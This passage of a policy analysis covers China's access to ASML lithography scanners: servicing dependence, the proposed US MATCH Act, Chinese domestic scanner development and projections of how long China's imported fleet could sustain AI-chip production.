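Developers have partly worked around the shortage by renting computing power abroad. Aqib Zakaria, a co-host of the ChinaTalk interview, estimated that Chinese-designed chips in China provided around a million H100-equivalents, compared with more than 30 million available in the US. Chinese firms could reach nearly another million through data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government has more control over these data centres because it can press their owners to cut off access.

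The software is improving too. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since released tools that make Ascend easier for other developers to use, and in November 2026 it tuned its DeepInfer software for the 950DT. Better software gets more work out of each chip without using more wafers or memory.

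There is much less evidence about military use. According to Space War, the House committee warned in its report on equipment sales that toolmakers were supplying "the forges of future weapons and surveillance tools". Washington has also restricted SMIC and YMTC for their military ties. Those ties are a reason for concern about who controls the factories, but they are not evidence that the Chinese military uses Ascend chips.

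## How long the scanners can be kept running or replaced

A scanner needs regular servicing by its manufacturer. ASML still services its machines in Chinese factories, including some known to make 7nm chips, because the Dutch government restricts sales but not most maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap, since US rules already stop KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing their tools in the same factories. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law that would narrow the gap. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines, China's output would depend on how fast they deteriorated and how soon Chinese companies could build their own.

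### What a scanner needs to stay in specification

The laser that supplies the scanner's light wears out fastest. It fires an electric discharge through a gas containing argon and fluorine about 6,000 times a second. Each discharge erodes the electrodes slightly, and the factory has to replace the chamber that holds them after tens of billions of pulses. A laser that never paused would fire about 189 billion pulses a year, so a busy scanner needs a new chamber every year or so. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, and Gigaphoton of Japan make nearly all of these lasers.

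Other parts last longer but make printing worse before they fail. Ultraviolet light slowly degrades the optics, and the seals that contain the water and the surface that holds the wafer flat both wear. If that surface wears unevenly by a few nanometres, the wafer bends and the pattern lands in the wrong place. On a machine with an overlay rating of 2.5 nm, that is enough to ruin a fine layer. Engineers therefore print and measure test wafers regularly, then update the software that corrects for drift. The factory's own staff do much of this work, but ASML supplies the replacement modules, the diagnostic software and the specialists for difficult faults.

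Servicing a scanner costs little compared with buying one. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China, $1–1.5 billion. Even if all of it came from the 343 immersion scanners, that would be $3–4.4 million each, or 4–6% of the $73 million that Chinese firms paid for a recent one. If owners lost ASML's service, they would probably pay another supplier several times as much.

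### What happens without the vendor

CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) predicts that cutting off maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet within a year. It bases this on an unnamed expert's remark that ASML's tools need the company's maintenance about every six months. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, more cautiously says Huawei's fleet could be obsolete within a few years. Neither gives any data on machines that have lost vendor support. The six-month interval is also weak evidence because it doesn't show how long a scanner keeps working after a missed visit.

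A scanner can degrade by breaking down more often, running slower or aligning layers less accurately. If its overlay error grew from 2.5 to 4 nm, it could no longer print the hardest 7nm layers, but it would still be good enough for most of a 28nm chip. The fleet would therefore lose its value for making AI chips before it stopped working, unless owners kept their best parts and engineers for a few advanced lines.

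The nearest precedent is the October 2022 rules, which cut off American companies' support for their equipment at SMIC's advanced factories. SMIC still brought its denser N+3 process into production three years later. The loss of support probably hurt, since SMIC reportedly had more breakdowns and more defective chips, but it did not stop production, which counts against the strongest version of CNAS's claim. Losing support for scanners may hurt more, though, because Chinese companies can replace some of the American tools but don't yet make a proven substitute for an NXT:1980i.

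Owners can stockpile parts in advance, as they did with scanners and HBM, or strip them from older or idle machines. China probably has plenty of these machines, though their parts don't always fit other models. Nobody outside these companies knows how many spare parts they hold.

China could also supply its DUV fleet with second-hand and reverse-engineered parts. According to the AI Futures Project, which cites Reuters, China's EUV project bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates reverse-engineer components for the project. These methods should work better for DUV because far more DUV machines and parts are in circulation.

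Independent service firms and former ASML employees could do some of the routine work and install the measuring equipment and software that improve overlay. Replacing a projection lens would be much harder because ASML gets its lenses only from Zeiss, but a lens normally lasts for many years.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act aims to make allied export rules as strict as American ones. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April. Both sponsors are Republicans, and each bill has Democratic co-sponsors.

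The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would end buyer-by-buyer licensing of the 1980i. It would require a licence to export any immersion scanner to anywhere in China, with a policy of refusing it. Existing factories owned by foreign companies, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, would be exempt. Transfers within China would also need a licence, so moving a scanner from a 28nm factory to a 7nm one without permission would break US law, although American officials would still have to find out about it.

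The Senate bill also restricts nearly all equipment and parts going to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, their affiliates, and any Chinese maker of chipmaking tools. The restriction on toolmakers matters because a Chinese scanner company may need foreign components. The bill defines "servicing" to include calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, so ASML could not avoid the rule by advising customers over video.

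US agencies would list the equipment and factories within 60 days and negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries for 150 days. If one of those countries had not adopted equivalent controls by then, and the agencies certified that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's machines. The legal basis would be American content or technology in the machine, including any chip inside it made with American tools.

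The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) was almost as strict at first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. In June, Baumgartner proposed a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill.

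| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House text for the defence bill, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| New immersion scanners for Chinese-owned factories | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing of scanners already in China | Licence needed, policy of refusal | Licence needed, policy of refusal | Licence needed, no policy of refusal |
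| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

For the existing fleet, the most important difference between the two texts is in servicing. Under the Senate text, ASML would have to stop work in Chinese-owned factories. Under the June text, it would need American permission if the Netherlands did not adopt matching rules, and officials could grant it. The June text also requires US and allied governments to review servicing applications "under the same standard". American toolmakers already can't service advanced Chinese factories, so a strict administration could use that phrase to refuse ASML too.

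In November, three House committee chairmen asked Congress to put the MATCH Act in the defence bill, and Ricketts's office expected Congress to do so (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman and the last senator whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that toolmakers would need US permission to service tools instead of being banned from doing so.

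Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December. Both houses must still pass the bill, as they have passed one every year for half a century, and the president must sign it. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the allies' deadline at eight months, which matches the 240 days in the House text. If the president signs the bill at the end of December, the deadline would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

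That delay would give Chinese firms another chance to buy ahead. At the 2024–25 pace of about 90 scanners a year, they could import roughly 60 in 240 days and 75 in 300. Buying has slowed since, so these are upper estimates. The delay leaves a bigger gap for parts, because a chipmaker can store several years' supply in a single building. All versions of the bill mention the risk of stockpiling, but only in the conditions for granting an extension.

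### The case for cutting off sales and service

Brown and Khan want to end all sales of immersion scanners to China because their projections show the fleet's long-run potential growing with each year of imports. Supporters of a service ban add that the scanners already in China are useful only while they keep running. CNAS says ASML's maintenance could extend their lives to as much as 30 years. It also argues that China's advanced factories probably obtained some of their equipment in violation of US rules, which would give governments a legal reason to refuse service.

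A common objection to tighter rules is that they push China to develop its own machines. CNAS replies that Beijing has already pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade, whatever Washington did. This argument is persuasive about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese chipmakers, who decide which machines to install. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML scanners remain the better economic choice for Chinese firms that can get them, because they have higher yield and throughput. A ban would therefore push chipmakers toward Chinese machines even if Beijing's policy stayed the same.

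John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use the machines it buys from ASML to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market, IO+ reports.

### The case against

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang. ASML also has money at stake. It expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+ puts the amount at risk at up to $9 billion, far more than the service revenue alone. Hindustan Times makes the serious argument that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML and other toolmakers ahead, but ASML can fall back on strong demand for its EUV machines. American toolmakers and Tokyo Electron get an even larger share of their revenue from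 China.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government wants to stop the bill altogether. In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

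Other European governments object mainly to the method. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls, not impose them on each other. The White House reportedly told the EU that the bill was Congress's idea, which leaves the Europeans some hope that the administration will enforce it leniently. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said implementing the act was up to the administration, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the issue with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

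Some American critics of the MATCH Act would rather leave the matter to the president. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, argues that Trump already has enough leverage over the Dutch, and that fixed deadlines take away concessions he could offer. In 2019 the US persuaded the Dutch to block the export of an EUV machine that was outside US jurisdiction. But US officials have also asked for an end to ASML's servicing in China, and it continues. ChinaTalk notes that the controls have had no substantive update since December 2024, so the bill's supporters have some reason to doubt that a president will act without a deadline.

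China would probably retaliate, as even CNAS accepts. IO+ expects it to further limit exports of critical raw materials to the US and Europe. IO+ also reports that China adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law if it stopped servicing a scanner under contract to comply with American law. Its Chinese staff and offices would be exposed, and the company would have to weigh Chinese penalties against American ones.

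The bill would also affect ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times. This limit may take longer to have an effect than the newspaper suggests, because China's existing scanners appear to have a lot of spare capacity. Losing service would hurt these factories more than losing access to new machines. If parts became scarce, Beijing would probably send them to SMIC's AI chip lines first, leaving too few for makers of chips for cars and appliances.

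### Would a service ban hand over the machines?

@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, shares Washington's goal of keeping China behind, but argues in *Lithography War* (2026) that a service ban would help China catch up. Under its service contracts, ASML's engineers maintain the machines and see data that even the factories can't read. If ASML left, the owners would probably turn to Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese company now starting to build immersion scanners. Aishengna would get about 350 machines to study, worth over $25 billion, along with the production data that ASML uses to improve its designs. Hindustan Times, citing the same engineer, adds that Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff.

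A service ban would add little to what Chinese companies can learn from the scanners' hardware, because they already own the machines and are physically able to take one apart. A ban would make it easier to study many scanners, but engineers can learn most of what they need from the parts of the first few.

The data could matter more than a disassembled scanner, which shows how ASML built the machine but not how its performance drifts over millions of wafers or which adjustments fix which faults. That knowledge takes years to collect, and a newcomer with no machines in production can't get it. But the factories can't read the data, which suggests that ASML protects it, and that protection would remain after the contract ended. @lithos_graphein is confident that Aishengna could get in, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it could.

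CNAS had partly answered this point a year earlier, arguing that China has few skilled lithography engineers, so keeping the old machines running would take people away from building new ones. That seems right for the first few years. A company that plans to build 20 scanners next year would struggle to look after more than 300 as well. Over a longer period, though, repairing ASML machines every day would teach its engineers what a good scanner has to do.

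The argument also depends on Aishengna's level of skill. The service ban would do the most harm to US aims if Aishengna could keep the scanners productive but was still far from designing an equivalent machine. If it could not keep them accurate, China's 7nm output would fall, as supporters of the ban hope, and the data from the badly running machines would be less useful. If it could maintain them almost as well as ASML does, it would already be close to building its own.

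The engineer's argument about sales has more evidence behind it. @lithos_graphein argues that continued exports of the 1980i keep local rivals out, since even Nikon, whose scanners are as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced factories. SMEE's record fits this. It has had negligible sales of its 90nm DUV scanner since it built a prototype in 2011, while Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML. Local suppliers have gained ground in other types of equipment, where the controls took more products off the market. The broker Bernstein puts their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China at over a quarter in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021, Hindustan Times reports.

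An export ban creates demand for a domestic machine but doesn't ensure that China can build one. After seven years of being refused EUV scanners, China has one known prototype and no production tool. Immersion scanners may not follow the same pattern, because they are simpler than EUV scanners and China has hundreds to learn from.

If the final act lets ASML keep servicing scanners under American licenses, the machines would pass to Aishengna only where officials refuse a license. Refusals limited to SMIC's 7nm factories would give Aishengna perhaps a few dozen scanners to study. Aishengna could still learn from that many, but ASML would keep most of its contracts and most of the data.

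### Chinese-made immersion scanners

Aishengna's targets of about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027 add up to about ten weeks of ASML's output and less than a third of what Chinese companies imported in 2025. A delivered machine also needs months or years of adjustment before a chipmaker will use it to make products for sale.

SMIC has been testing another Chinese machine, a 28nm-class immersion scanner from the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. The Financial Times reported the tests in September 2025 and said mass production could begin as early as 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, there is little information on how many machines SMIC is testing or which layers they print. The layers matter because a scanner that prints a chip's coarse upper wiring is much easier to build than one that prints its transistors.

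SMEE, the older state-backed company, has made less progress. In the early 2010s it sold a simpler DUV machine that uses 248 nm light, earned about $50 million from it and then discontinued it. Its 28 nm model, the SSA800, is known mainly from rumours and statements. A shareholder announced a working 28 nm machine online in December 2023 and deleted the post soon afterwards. SMEE's successful products are machines for packaging chips, a business it moved into a new company, AMIES, in 2025.

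Reliance on foreign parts and materials is another weakness for Chinese scanner makers. ASML relied on suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss for optics, whereas many of China's component makers grew out of university research. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist used for DUV lithography in China, so even a fully Chinese scanner would need photoresist from Japan. The MATCH Act's restrictions on Chinese toolmakers would also cover components and materials, which could delay Aishengna's machines while increasing demand for them.

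Chinese-made scanners can raise AI chip output before they can print 7nm layers themselves. If 20 of them worked on 28nm chips at half the speed of a 1980i, they could free ten ASML machines for SMIC's advanced lines. Those ten could support production of 20,000 wafers of 7nm-class chips a month, about as many as Nikkei estimated China made in early 2026. SMIC isn't short of scanners today, so it would benefit only after solving its other equipment problems.

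### When a Chinese scanner might print 7nm chips

The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese-built immersion scanners will be in large-scale commercial use for 7nm chips. It takes the time ASML or the wider industry needed to get from one stage of development to a later one, and adds it to the year China reached the earlier stage. One version of the forecast tracks the industry as a whole, using SMEE to represent China. The other matches Yuliangsheng's prototype to the ASML machine it most resembles.

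| Chinese starting point | Equivalent elsewhere | Years from there to 7nm | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE founded, 2002 | First DUV research tool, 1988 | 30, to TSMC's 7nm production in 2018 | 2032 |
| SMEE's first 248 nm tool, 2011 | ASML's first 248 nm tool, 1991 | 27, to the same point | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 | 8, to the NXT:1980Di in 2015 | 2033 |
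| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 | 11, to TSMC's 7nm production in 2018 | 2036 |

The forecasts cluster around 2035, but they depend on their starting points. The comparison of Yuliangsheng's prototype with ASML's 2007 machines rests on press reports, and few outsiders have seen the prototype. If it were closer to the first immersion scanner, which ASML shipped in 2004, the same method would give 2036–2039. If Aishengna's 2026 machines match ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, it would give 2032–2035.

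ASML's history may also be a poor guide. ASML had to invent the technology, while Chinese companies know which designs worked and can hire people who built them. They also have generous state funding, stolen trade secrets and increasingly capable AI for software and simulation. However, ASML developed its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which wanted the machines and had more experience than Chinese chipmakers have now. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. The AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point for weighing these factors and does not try to estimate their combined effect.

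Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave an earlier date, saying in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. @lithos_graphein thinks 2030 is wrong, at least if China has to manage without its ASML scanners. A group of senior Chinese academics and industry executives proposed that the national plan running to 2030 aim for stable 14nm production on Chinese equipment and a fully domestic 7nm line in trial operation. Trial operation in 2030 would put large-scale 7nm use in the early 2030s, within the AI Futures Project's range. Patel's date is possible if "fully domestic" means machines for 28nm chips, but it would be surprising for 7nm.

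### How long the imported fleet has to last

If ASML lost permission to service scanners in late 2027, the fleet would have to last about three years going by Patel's date, or six to nine years going by the AI Futures Project's estimates from Yuliangsheng's prototype. SMIC would need about 30 working scanners to reach the output SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, and about 50 to reach the reported target of 100,000 wafers a month. The table shows how long the supply would last if a fixed share of the remaining machines went out of service each year. The rates are illustrative because nobody has published actual rates.

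| Share lost each year | All 298 scanners available, 30 needed | All 298 available, 50 needed | 100 available, 30 needed | 100 available, 50 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | 17 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 10 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |

If half the machines went out of service each year, which is one reading of CNAS's prediction, even the whole fleet could not keep SMIC's advanced lines running much beyond 2030. If 20% went out of service each year, the fleet could last until the mid-2030s, but only if Beijing gave up most of the country's memory and older-chip production. With 100 scanners available, which is more realistic, SMIC would run short in the early 2030s. These calculations leave out new Chinese-built machines, which would extend the time. They also leave out the loss of overlay accuracy in machines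 that still run, which would shorten it.

If officials keep granting service licences, the pressure disappears. About half of the fleet arrived in 2024 and 2025. If those scanners are properly maintained and last 30 years, the maximum lifespan CNAS gives, they could still be printing chips in the 2050s.
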